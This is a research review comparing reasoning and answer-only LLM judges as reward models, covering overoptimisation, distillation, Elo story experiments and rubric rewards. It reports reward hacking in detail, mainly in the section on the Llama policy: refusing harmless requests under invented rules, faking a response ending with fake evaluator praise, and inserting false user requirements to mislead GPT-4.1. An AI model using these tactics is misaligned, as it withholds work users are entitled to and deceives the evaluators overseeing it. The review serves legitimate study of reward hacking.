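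About 164,000 scored responses then served as training data for the smaller judges. The answer-only judges had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning along with its score, a step known as distillation. They then trained with GRPO, which rewarded a score $\hat s$ by its distance from the gold score $s$:

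$$r=1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}.$$

A score three points off still earned a reward of 0.89, and an invalid one earned −1. GRPO mainly improved the format, reducing malformed judgements, such as those where the judge repeated itself without stopping, from 5–10% after distillation alone to under 1%.

The researchers compared each judge's scores with the gold judge's on 738 held-out examples. Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha,

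$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two judges' scores for the same response, and $D_e$ is the difference expected if the scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, and the paper multiplies these values by 100. The examples came from the Tulu collection, so this measures agreement on a fixed dataset.

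The researchers trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B as policies against these judges, using about 117,000 other prompts. To make the reward finer than a whole number, they averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to an 8 and 0.4 to a 9, the reward is 8.4.

A reasoning judge used its extra compute for longer reasoning rather than repeated votes. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning. With at least 1,024 responses per step, a full run against it would need at least 1.2 billion tokens of judging.

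### Answer-only judges delay the decline

Before fine-tuning, reasoning made a clear difference to agreement with the gold judge for every size except the smallest, which often skipped its reasoning. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap. The 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge reached 87.8, above the 85.9 of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, so the static test would favour the answer-only judge.

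Every training run against an answer-only judge ended in severe overoptimisation. The proxy reward climbed, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the gold score fell. This happened with all three policies and all four judge sizes. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak gold score, as Gao and colleagues found for scalar reward models, but none prevented the fall. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest answer-only judge and the Llama policy, and the gold score showed the same pattern with each.

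A later experiment by Wang gives a partial comparison on school maths, using answer-only Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. By training steps 101 to 150, they were accepting 99%, 86% and 47% of a small policy's wrong answers, respectively. Because the rates cover only those steps, they don't settle whether a larger judge limits exploitation or only delays it.

### Reasoning judges and a late, steep rise

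The policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters again earned almost the maximum proxy reward, but this time their gold scores rose too. The gold scores rose fairly slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies had by then discovered an effective strategy.

Many experiments would have ended too early to show this. By step 700, a run had produced at least 716,800 responses, more than nine times as many as a complete 300-step run by Lyu and colleagues.

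Using a reasoning judge did not by itself prevent reward exploitation. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak score from the gold judge than those trained against its answer-only counterpart. Their scores still fell afterward, though less severely. The researchers also tried the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without fine-tuning. It soon gave higher rewards, but scores from the gold judge showed only limited improvement.

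### What the Llama policy had learned

Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same strategy throughout. In an example from step 1,100, the user asked for a short essay on an ordinary subject. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules did not allow it. It then wrote a line suggesting that the response was over, followed by an assessment, worded as if by an evaluator, that praised the refusal. The policy also invented a set of rules that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for, and repeated several times that the refusal was correct.

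The judge receives the response between two markers, with instructions to treat everything between them as the policy's work. A convincing false ending before the second marker can make the rest of the response look like someone else wrote it. The invented rules then change what counts as a good response, because refusing would be correct if the request really were forbidden.

The strategy worked on the gold judge in this example. The judge's written reasoning treated the invented rules as real, concluded that the policy was right to refuse and found nothing adversarial, and the judge gave the top score of 9.

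Warning the judge did not solve the problem. The original prompt already contained the rule against manipulative responses. The researchers then changed the prompt's format and structure, added wording aimed at this strategy, and put rules in the system message, which is reserved for the developer's instructions. The gold judge still failed to detect the strategy, although OpenAI had taken planted instructions and the priority of different instructions into account when training it.

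### The same policies under GPT-4.1

To see whether the strategy worked elsewhere, Liu and colleagues tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with 500 difficult prompts, such as software and maths problems, and 250 creative-writing prompts. The judge, GPT-4.1, compares each response with one from a baseline model, so a score of 50% means doing as well as the baseline. The baseline was o3-mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing.

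The researchers also trained a Llama policy against pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters. The judge compared each response with the others to the same prompt, and the reward was the share of them that the response beat. This took about six times as long as training with a pointwise judge, so the researchers did not try it at a larger scale. The results were similar to those of the pointwise runs. The answer-only judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs and led to severe overoptimisation, while the reasoning judge agreed on 94.8% and led to strong results under the gold judge.

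The table gives the two Llama policies' scores as percentages, with three other models for comparison. The adjusted scores correct for differences in style, such as length.

| Model | Creative writing, adjusted | Hard prompts, adjusted | Creative writing, unadjusted | Hard prompts, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama policy, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
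| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 | 31.8 | 8.7 |

An 8-billion-parameter model came close to o3, and GPT-4.1 rated the pairwise policy's responses well above its own. The comparison doesn't include the original Llama-3.1-8B, but Nemotron-70B, a much larger model from the same family, scored only 36.4 and 8.2. Better writing and problem-solving are therefore unlikely to account for most of the two policies' scores.

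The policy trained against the pairwise judge used a different form of deception. It did attempt the task, then added a false version of the user's request with extra requirements that its response already met. It also wrote a long series of false endings and repeatedly praised its own work. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own, which put the other response at a disadvantage.

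Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts include a safeguard that tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. In one published example, GPT-4.1 wrote its answer to fit the invented requirements, then marked the rival response down for ignoring them. The safeguard may have worked better against simple refusals. The creative-writing instructions don't include it, and the pointwise policy scored 89.6% on creative-writing prompts and 39.1% on hard prompts, though other differences between the two kinds of prompt could also explain the gap.

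### Shorter and longer reasoning

If reasoning itself produced the rising gold scores, more reasoning should raise them further. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge reason at low, medium and high effort, and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning from each level.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
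| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high proxy rewards sooner and overoptimised more than those trained against the medium-effort judge. Medium effort gave better policies, most noticeably from Qwen2.5, but their gold scores were lower on average than those obtained with high effort.

These results favour longer reasoning, but they don't isolate its effect. Each judge had different weights, and agreement with the gold judge rose with reasoning length. The low-effort judge also had less training data, about 125,000 examples compared with about 165,000 for each of the others, because the researchers kept only cases in which the gold judge gave the same score as it had at high effort. A judge trained on 982 tokens of the gold judge's reasoning per example, rather than 43, may also imitate the gold judge more closely, including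 its mistakes.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

The control experiments help separate a judge's accuracy from how it learned to reason. In one, the researchers trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without distillation. These judges wrote out their reasoning, but were trained on the gold judge's scores and not on its reasoning.

In another experiment, a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge received some of the gold judge's guidance in a different form, as a list of criteria for each prompt. The gold judge wrote these criteria from the user's request and the scoring rules. The smaller judge received them during its own training and again when it scored the policy's responses.

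| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 4 billion, distilled | 85.9 | High and rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled | 89.3 | High and rising |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, GRPO only | 85.1 | Overoptimisation |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, GRPO only | 86.0 | Overoptimisation |
| Answer-only, 14 billion | 87.8 | Overoptimisation |
| Answer-only, 14 billion, with criteria | 89.7 | Overoptimisation |

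Static agreement can't explain this pattern. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO alone both reasoned before scoring and had almost the same agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, but only the distilled judge led to high gold scores. The answer-only judge with written criteria had the highest agreement in the table, yet policies trained against it still overoptimised.

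Unlike the others, the two successful judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Raychev and colleagues, whose reasoning judges also had no gold reasoning to learn from, found that policies trained against those judges were usually rated lower than policies trained against answer-only judges. Distillation may also have affected how long the judges reasoned, so length may explain part of the difference.

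### What a rising gold score measures

Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising how a judge reasons, and not only its final score, can be critical. But training a judge to copy the gold judge's reasoning could raise the gold score in two ways. The judge may learn to recognise good work more reliably, or it may learn to make the gold judge's mistakes.

Suppose a policy starts by writing honest responses worth 6, and training leads it to an exploit that is worth 1 but that the judge used in training scores at 9.

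| | Before | After, if the gold judge rejects the exploit | After, if the gold judge has the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy reward | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Gold score | 6 | 1 | 9 |

The middle column would look like the answer-only runs, and the last column would look like the distilled runs. Users would be equally badly off in both.

The Llama policy's outputs are strong evidence that the last column describes at least the later part of its run. The gold judge gave top marks to a refusal of a harmless request, although its instructions prioritized carrying out the request. The controls also support this interpretation. Policies exploited reasoning judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning too, but those exploits did not work on the gold judge. Exploits worked on both judges only when the training judge had been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning,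 as one would expect if distillation increased the correlation between the two judges' errors.

GPT-4.1 was also deceived, even though none of the smaller judges had learned from its reasoning, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. Both large models must share some of the copied weaknesses.

It is unclear how much of the earlier, slower rise was real improvement, because the detailed example comes from step 1,100 and Liu and colleagues do not report human ratings at any stage. The two Qwen policies are even harder to interpret. Their gold scores also rose under the distilled judges, though not to the Llama policy's level. Some of those gains could be real, since the published examples of deception all come from Llama policies.

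One easy test would be to have the answer-only judges score the Llama policy's outputs. If they rejected the false refusals that the reasoning judges accepted, this would suggest that reasoning had introduced a new weakness. If they also accepted the refusals, the weakness did not come from reasoning, and the Llama policy had not learned to exploit it in the answer-only runs because easier exploits were available.

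Math problems have known correct answers, so experiments on them don't have to rely on an unreliable gold judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared a judge's rewards with the correct answers to competition-style problems. The paper is mainly about adding a critic that argues against the policy's solution, but the baseline run had only a policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and a judge, the smaller Flash Lite.

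The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share in the policy's favour. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward continued to rise. Training on correct answers reached 77%. A still weaker judge led to exploitation sooner. Repeated voting did not prevent exploitation here, and without a single-vote run for comparison, it is unclear whether voting slowed it.

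### Frequency, cost, detection and transfer

By the end of its run, the Llama policy was exploiting the judge almost constantly, since the researchers found the same strategy throughout the outputs they inspected. They give no comparable count for the Qwen policies or for the answer-only runs. Near-maximum rewards together with poor gold scores suggest that exploitation was widespread in the answer-only runs too, so the study doesn't show that reasoning made exploitation rarer or more common.

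Liu and colleagues attribute the Llama policy's unusual success to differences between the starting models. The results of Lyu and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that Llama may have happened to produce early versions of the strategy more often, giving the judge more chances to reward them.

The Llama policy trained against the pointwise judge probably lost much of its quality, because a user who asks for an essay and receives a refusal gets nothing useful. The study did not reliably measure this loss, since its only measure of quality during training went up. The policy trained against the pairwise judge at least attempted the task, so each response may have done less damage, even though GPT-4.1 scored it higher.

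Exploitation became much harder to detect with automated evaluation. In the answer-only runs, the widening gap between proxy reward and gold score was a clear warning. In the distilled runs, both scores rose and the benchmark result looked like a success. A person reading the outputs could see the problem immediately. Counting refusals of harmless requests would probably have revealed it too, but would have missed the other Llama policy, which answered its prompts and then altered them.

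The study's strongest evidence concerns whether exploits transfer to other judges. Exploits learned against distilled reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold judge and, on the Arena-Hard benchmark, from GPT-4.1, while those learned against answer-only judges did not earn high scores from the gold judge. Both the gold judge and GPT-4.1 are OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that other developers' models lack. Arena-Hard also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are more stable and reproducible. They did not report Arena-Hard scores for the policies trained against answer-only judges, so the study does not show whether those exploits also work on GPT-4.1.

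Two experiments on school maths show that exploits can transfer between model families, though neither used reasoning judges like these. Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges in training. The answers that policies learned against the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge. Those learned against the two larger Qwen judges raised its acceptance of wrong answers by 7% to 36% of the maximum possible increase. However, some of the answers learned against the largest judge were correct, and the checking program had misread them.

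*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a Gemma policy trained on verdicts from its own model. In two runs with exploitation, the share of wrong answers that a separate Qwen judge accepted rose from 35% to 62–64%. In a run without exploitation, it stayed about the same.

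## An experiment in which reasoning judges gave lower-rated policies

In October 2026, seven months after Liu and colleagues published their comparison, Raychev and colleagues reported a contrary result. They trained policies to write short stories, some against reasoning judges and some against answer-only judges. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave a higher peak rating to the policy trained against the answer-only judge.

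### From Reddit votes to a gold judge

The stories came from a Reddit forum where users answer a writing prompt and vote on each other's work. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned the votes into pairs of stories with a known winner. The researchers kept stories with at least ten votes and dropped pairs whose vote totals differed by less than 25%. The winner also had to be the later story, so that it could not have won by having more time to collect votes. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side. These labels measure popularity, and many voters may have read only one of the two stories.

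Raychev and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold judge. It is an answer-only judge, which made it practical to rate thousands of stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.

The gold judge then labelled almost 22,000 more pairs of Reddit stories, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those labels. Static accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with the gold judge about stories written by people.

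### Training the smaller judges

The smaller judges had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the gold judge's verdict through supervised training. The reasoning judges trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The gold judge doesn't produce reasoning, so they had none to copy.

The researchers chose GRPO after comparing methods on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Without training, it agreed with the gold judge on 60.0% of pairs. Training it to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model raised this to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%. Fein and colleagues had found that reasoning lowered the accuracy of story judges from 78% to 72%, but their judges had learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1. Whether reasoning helps a judge of fiction seems to depend on how the judge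 learned to reason.

The researchers also tried to reward consistency, by doubling the reward for a correct verdict when most of the judge's sampled verdicts were right with the stories in either order. The bonus had almost no effect, because it doubled every correct reward in a group at once. If $a_i$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with group average $\bar a$ and standard deviation $s$, GRPO computes

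$$\frac{2a_i-2\bar a}{2s}=\frac{a_i-\bar a}{s},$$

which is the advantage without the bonus.

The policies were also Qwen3 models, trained with online DPO. Each of the eight settings had two runs, one against a reasoning judge and one against an answer-only judge of the same size. Five settings paired a 4-billion-parameter policy with each size of judge, and the other three paired a 4-billion-parameter judge with policies of 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each run lasted about 460 steps, with 192 prompts per step and two stories per prompt, so it produced about 177,000 stories.

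### Elo ratings and the eight settings

Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold judge compared stories from different runs and stages of training. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two versions of a policy have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the chance that the gold judge prefers a story from the first is

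$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among contestants rated together by the same judge, so a rating from the training judge can't be compared with one from the gold judge.

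The table gives the answer-only run's peak rating minus the reasoning run's, and converts the difference into a chance of winning.

| Policy size | Judge size | Peak gap in Elo (95% interval) | Chance that the answer-only run's story wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
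| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

The average gap is 126 points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals come from recalculating the ratings on 200 random resamples of the recorded comparisons. They therefore show how much the gap depends on which comparisons the gold judge happened to make, but not how much it would change if the training were repeated, because each policy was trained only once.

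A peak rating can also be due to chance when a run is unstable. In a separate set of ratings, one policy trained against a reasoning judge lost 76 points in its last ten steps. Averaging each run's five best ratings reduces this problem. The mean gap is then 107 points, and the answer-only judge again produces the higher-rated policy in seven settings.

The gap grew after the policies' ratings peaked. From peak to final rating, policies trained with answer-only judges lost an average of 60 points, while those trained with reasoning judges lost 130. Adding this 70-point difference to the gap at the peaks puts the answer-only policies almost 200 points ahead at the end, enough to win about three in four comparisons.

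At least one of the declines was clearly overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 in its reasoning judge's ratings but fell from 803 to 501 in the gold ratings.

The researchers also trained policies against 4-billion-parameter judges that had not been trained on stories. The reasoning judge produced the better policy, with a peak rating of 542, compared with 476 for the answer-only judge. With trained judges, the order reversed, at 803 for reasoning and 961 for answer-only. By step 460, the policy from the untrained reasoning judge had overtaken the policy from the trained one, 542 to 501. This suggests that the problem came from what the reasoning judge learned during GRPO rather than from reasoning itself.

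### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

In one test, Raychev and colleagues compared versions of the same judge rather than different kinds of judge. They saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its own GRPO training and trained a separate policy against each version.

| Judge's training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
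| Static accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The version from step 250 led to a better policy than the version from step 300, even though its accuracy was three points lower. Both versions reason before giving a verdict and were trained on the same labels with the same method, so neither format nor training method can explain the difference. The difference could still be due to chance, because this is a single comparison with one policy per judge and no confidence interval. The runs were also shorter than the main ones, using 40,000 prompts instead of 90,000.

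One possible explanation is that the judge became better at comparing Reddit stories and worse at comparing the policy's. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports that scalar reward models were poor teachers and tended to cause reward exploitation when they were accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on the policy's own. Raychev and colleagues could not check this explanation because their records don't show which of the two judges' verdicts were about the same pair of stories.

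They also show why average accuracy can't determine the result of online DPO, even if it is measured on the policy's own stories. Take a pair in which one story is really better, and let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy favours that story than the reference model does, measured as a difference in log-probabilities. With the correct verdict, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reference model holds the policy back. A wrong verdict changes the sign inside the function, and since $\sigma(u)/\sigma(-u)=e^{u}$, the loss changes by

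$$-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)+\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)=\beta\Delta.$$

The mistake therefore changes the update by $\beta$ times the gradient of $\Delta$, and this gradient differs for every pair. Two judges that are wrong equally often can push the policy in different directions, depending on which pairs they get wrong. They can also lead the trainer to discard different pairs.

### Larger judges and larger policies

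With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the peak gold rating rose with judge size, from 1,488 with the 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with the 8-billion and 1,719 with the 14-billion, which was three and a half times the size of the policy. Size helped reasoning judges less consistently. The peak rating was 1,507 with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, slightly higher than the 1,451 with the 14-billion.

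Raychev and colleagues summarised the 16 runs with a formula that relates a policy's rating to the logarithms of the policy's and judge's sizes. When a policy's rating is taken as the average of its run's five best ratings, doubling the judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size is associated with gains of 176 and 119 points, respectively. The formula has six fitted numbers for only 16 runs, so these figures are rough descriptions of the data, not forecasts. Even so, doubling the judge's size appears to matter about as much as the choice between reasoning and answering directly.

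The study doesn't match its judges for compute, but another result allows a rough comparison. Jayarao and colleagues found that a small Qwen3 judge used 1.8 times as much arithmetic when it reasoned. At that ratio, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge in this study would use about as much arithmetic as the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge, whose policy peaked 212 points higher. The ratio depends on the length of the stories and the reasoning, so the true figure could be quite different.

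Larger policies peaked sooner when trained against a reasoning judge. With the judge fixed at 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses faster, which would also explain why the largest policy had the largest gap in the table. This is a guess, because there was only one run per size.

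### How far the result depends on the gold judge

The gold judge is an answer-only Qwen3 model with supervised training, and so are the judges that produced the higher-rated policies. If the gold judge shares their mistakes about the policies' stories, it will overrate the answer-only runs.

This explanation has to account for the static test, in which the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge *more* often. To reconcile the two, Raychev and colleagues suggest that a judge trained on Reddit stories may fall back on its original model's preferences when it reads stories unlike those in its training, and that the gold judge and the answer-only judges may have similar preferences to fall back on. An easy test, which nobody has reported, would be to have the gold judge and its original model both compare pairs of Reddit stories, early policy stories and late policy stories. If the hypothesis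 is right, the two should agree more on the late stories than on the Reddit ones.

The researchers had a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compare the best answer-only and reasoning policies on 80 pairs of stories. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. They call this inconclusive, which is fair as to which policy wrote better stories, but it suggests the gap is smaller than the gold ratings imply. Half of the pairs came from the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and half from the one with 14-billion-parameter judges. The gold ratings imply that the answer-only policy would win 69% of the first half and 82% of the second, or about 60 of the 80 pairs. It won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, both too few to fit those rates.

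We would expect some shortfall from a judge with different instructions, and random errors would also pull its results towards 50%. But the second judge's results don't support a gap as large as the one in the gold judge's results. The second judge can't replace human readers either, because it belongs to the same model family and also answers without reasoning.

Another reason for caution is that the answer-only policy's stories were repetitive. When 4-billion-parameter policies trained against 4-billion-parameter judges, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. That policy also repeated lines more often than the reasoning judge's policy did. A judge that reads two stories at a time can't notice that hundreds of others open identically, so neither the reward nor the gold rating penalised the shared opening. The study didn't test whether this opening improves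 a story or merely pleases the judges, so it's unclear whether it counts as exploitation.

Evidence from human readers for judges trained on Reddit votes is limited. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts, used a scalar reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt, and asked 46 people to compare them. The readers generally agreed with the reward model's rankings. But neither GPT model had been trained against that reward model, so the study didn't test it on stories written to exploit it.

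The experiment used the same 1,000 Reddit pairs to test the gold judge and the smaller judges, and used prompts from those pairs to rate the policies. Anything unusual about those prompts would affect all three measurements.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
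| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | Qwen3-32B trained on votes, answer-only |
| Training of the main reasoning judges | The gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts alone |
| Form of the reward | Mostly a score from 0 to 9 | Choice between two stories |
| Policy training | GRPO without a KL penalty | Online DPO with a reference model |
| Length of a run | Up to 1,200 steps, over 1.2 million responses | About 460 steps, 177,000 stories |
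| Policies with the higher gold scores | Those trained against reasoning judges | Usually those trained against answer-only judges |

The difference in judge training, shown in the table, explains much of the apparent contradiction. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies trained against those judges also overoptimised. Both studies found that reasoning judges trained this way do not reliably produce lasting gains. The finding is stronger because it appeared with two gold judges, two training algorithms and two kinds of task, although all the smaller judges in both studies were Qwen3 models.

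Reasoning judges may have produced lower-rated policies because GRPO rewards a judge for its verdict, which can reinforce any reasoning that happens to lead to the right one. Such reasoning may work on ordinary responses but fail on the unusual ones that a policy learns to write. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and neither study checked whether the judges' reasoning got worse as the policies changed.

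None of this explains why the results for answer-only judges differed between the two studies. In the earlier study, every policy trained against an answer-only judge ended up severely overoptimised. In the later study, such policies lost only 60 points on average, and some were still close to their best when training stopped.

The length of the runs may account for part of this. A complete run by Raychev and colleagues produced no more responses than Liu and colleagues had collected by about step 170. The most interesting changes in Liu and colleagues' gold scores came long after that. Another experiment with story-writing policies suggests that the answer-only runs had not gone far enough to do damage. When the researchers lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, which lets the policy move further from the reference model, the peak gold rating rose from under 400 to 1,122. If the policy had mainly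 been exploiting errors that the gold judge could recognise, the extra freedom should have lowered its rating.

The other main possible explanation is that the training judges share flaws with the gold judge, which could affect both studies. In Liu and colleagues' study, the gold judge reasons, and it gave the best scores to policies whose judges had copied its reasoning. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the gold judge was answer-only, and the answer-only judges usually won. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits the pattern too. It compares an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts with a probe, a light classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643, against 0.594 for the other, and the probe used about a tenth of the judging time. But the probe had learned from GPT-4o's labels,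 and GPT-4o also scored the policies.

In each case, the final evaluator rated highest the policy trained with the judge most similar to it. Shared mistakes explain much of the high rating of the Llama policy that Liu and colleagues examined, but it is not known whether they also explain the ratings of the story-writing policies.

### Isolating the judge's compute

Neither study establishes the effect of extra compute alone. The trained reasoning and answer-only judges have different weights. The untrained judges in the story experiment were the same model with reasoning on and off, but that comparison used only one policy per mode and relied on the gold judge's ratings. Two other experiments from 2026 provide more evidence.

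Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, kept the judge's weights fixed and changed only what it wrote. The judge gave a verdict alone, a short critique followed by a verdict, or a verdict followed by a short critique. They trained small policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, and gpt-oss-120b scored the results. Writing the critique first led to a higher score than giving the verdict alone in seven of 16 comparisons, a lower score in eight and the same score in one.

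Surprisingly, writing the critique *after* the verdict gave the highest score in 12 of the 16. A critique can't change a verdict that the judge has already written, so the advantage over the verdict alone must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Small differences between the other two versions could have the same causes. The critiques were also brief, so this experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from a thousand tokens of reasoning.

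In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of votes their judge used. The judge compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed set of reference responses, and the reward was the number of references the response beat. One version used a single vote per comparison, and the other used the majority of eight votes. Eight votes gave the better policy in 19 of 20 cases, by an average of 1.3 points, across two sizes of judge, two kinds of policy and five benchmarks. Further votes brought smaller and smaller gains.

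Scores also rose on the two of the five benchmarks that have known correct answers, so the improvement wasn't limited to ratings from another language model. This is the strongest evidence so far that giving an unchanged judge more compute can improve the policy. However, the gains are small, and the paper doesn't track true quality through a long training run, so it can't show whether voting prevents a later decline.

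A complete experiment would use one judge with fixed weights and vary only its reasoning budget (say, zero, 200, 1,000 or 4,000 tokens) or its number of votes (say, one, four or 16). The starting policy, prompts and training algorithm would stay the same.

The judge would need training beforehand in both reasoning and answering directly, since a judge trained only to reason would be at a disadvantage when answering directly. The rule that converts verdicts into rewards would also have to stay fixed. Wang and colleagues point out that a judge that has reasoned at length tends to give its chosen verdict a probability close to 1. A reward computed from that probability would become coarser as the reasoning grew longer, which could be mistaken for an effect of the reasoning itself. Computing the reward by counting wins instead of using the probability avoids this problem.

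The runs should last at least 1,200 steps, because the trend in gold scores changed after step 700 in the longer of the two studies. Each condition also needs several runs, to show whether results differ more between conditions than between repeats of the same condition. After training, the judge could score every policy's outputs both with and without reasoning. Exploits that succeed only when the judge reasons would be weaknesses that reasoning introduced.

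People would then compare outputs from different conditions without knowing which was which. They should see outputs from the same training steps rather than from each run's peak, since using a learned judge to choose the peak would bias the comparison in that judge's favor. They should also see several outputs from the same policy together, or they would miss a shared opening line, as the judges did.

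The human comparisons would be affordable. If one condition's true win rate is 67%, as the average gap in the story experiment implies, about 65 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a true win rate of 55% would take nearly 800 comparisons. Judging the training runs would cost far more. With 192 story pairs per step, each judged in both orders, a 1,200-step run needs about 460,000 judgements with one vote and 7.4 million with sixteen. At 1,000 tokens per judgement, the judge would write more than seven billion tokens in the sixteen-vote run.

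## Grading against written rubrics

Another way to spend more compute on a score is to replace one overall judgement with many small ones. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. A verifier answers yes or no for each criterion, and a program combines the answers into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

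$$R(y)=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds for response $y$, and 0 otherwise. A negative weight marks something the response should avoid, so the response earns credit for that criterion when the verifier finds that it does not hold.

Suppose a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe, and a policy writes two answers. The rubric here is invented.

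| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Describes the warning signs of bleeding | 3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −2 | No | No |
| Reward | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 12/12 = 1.00 |

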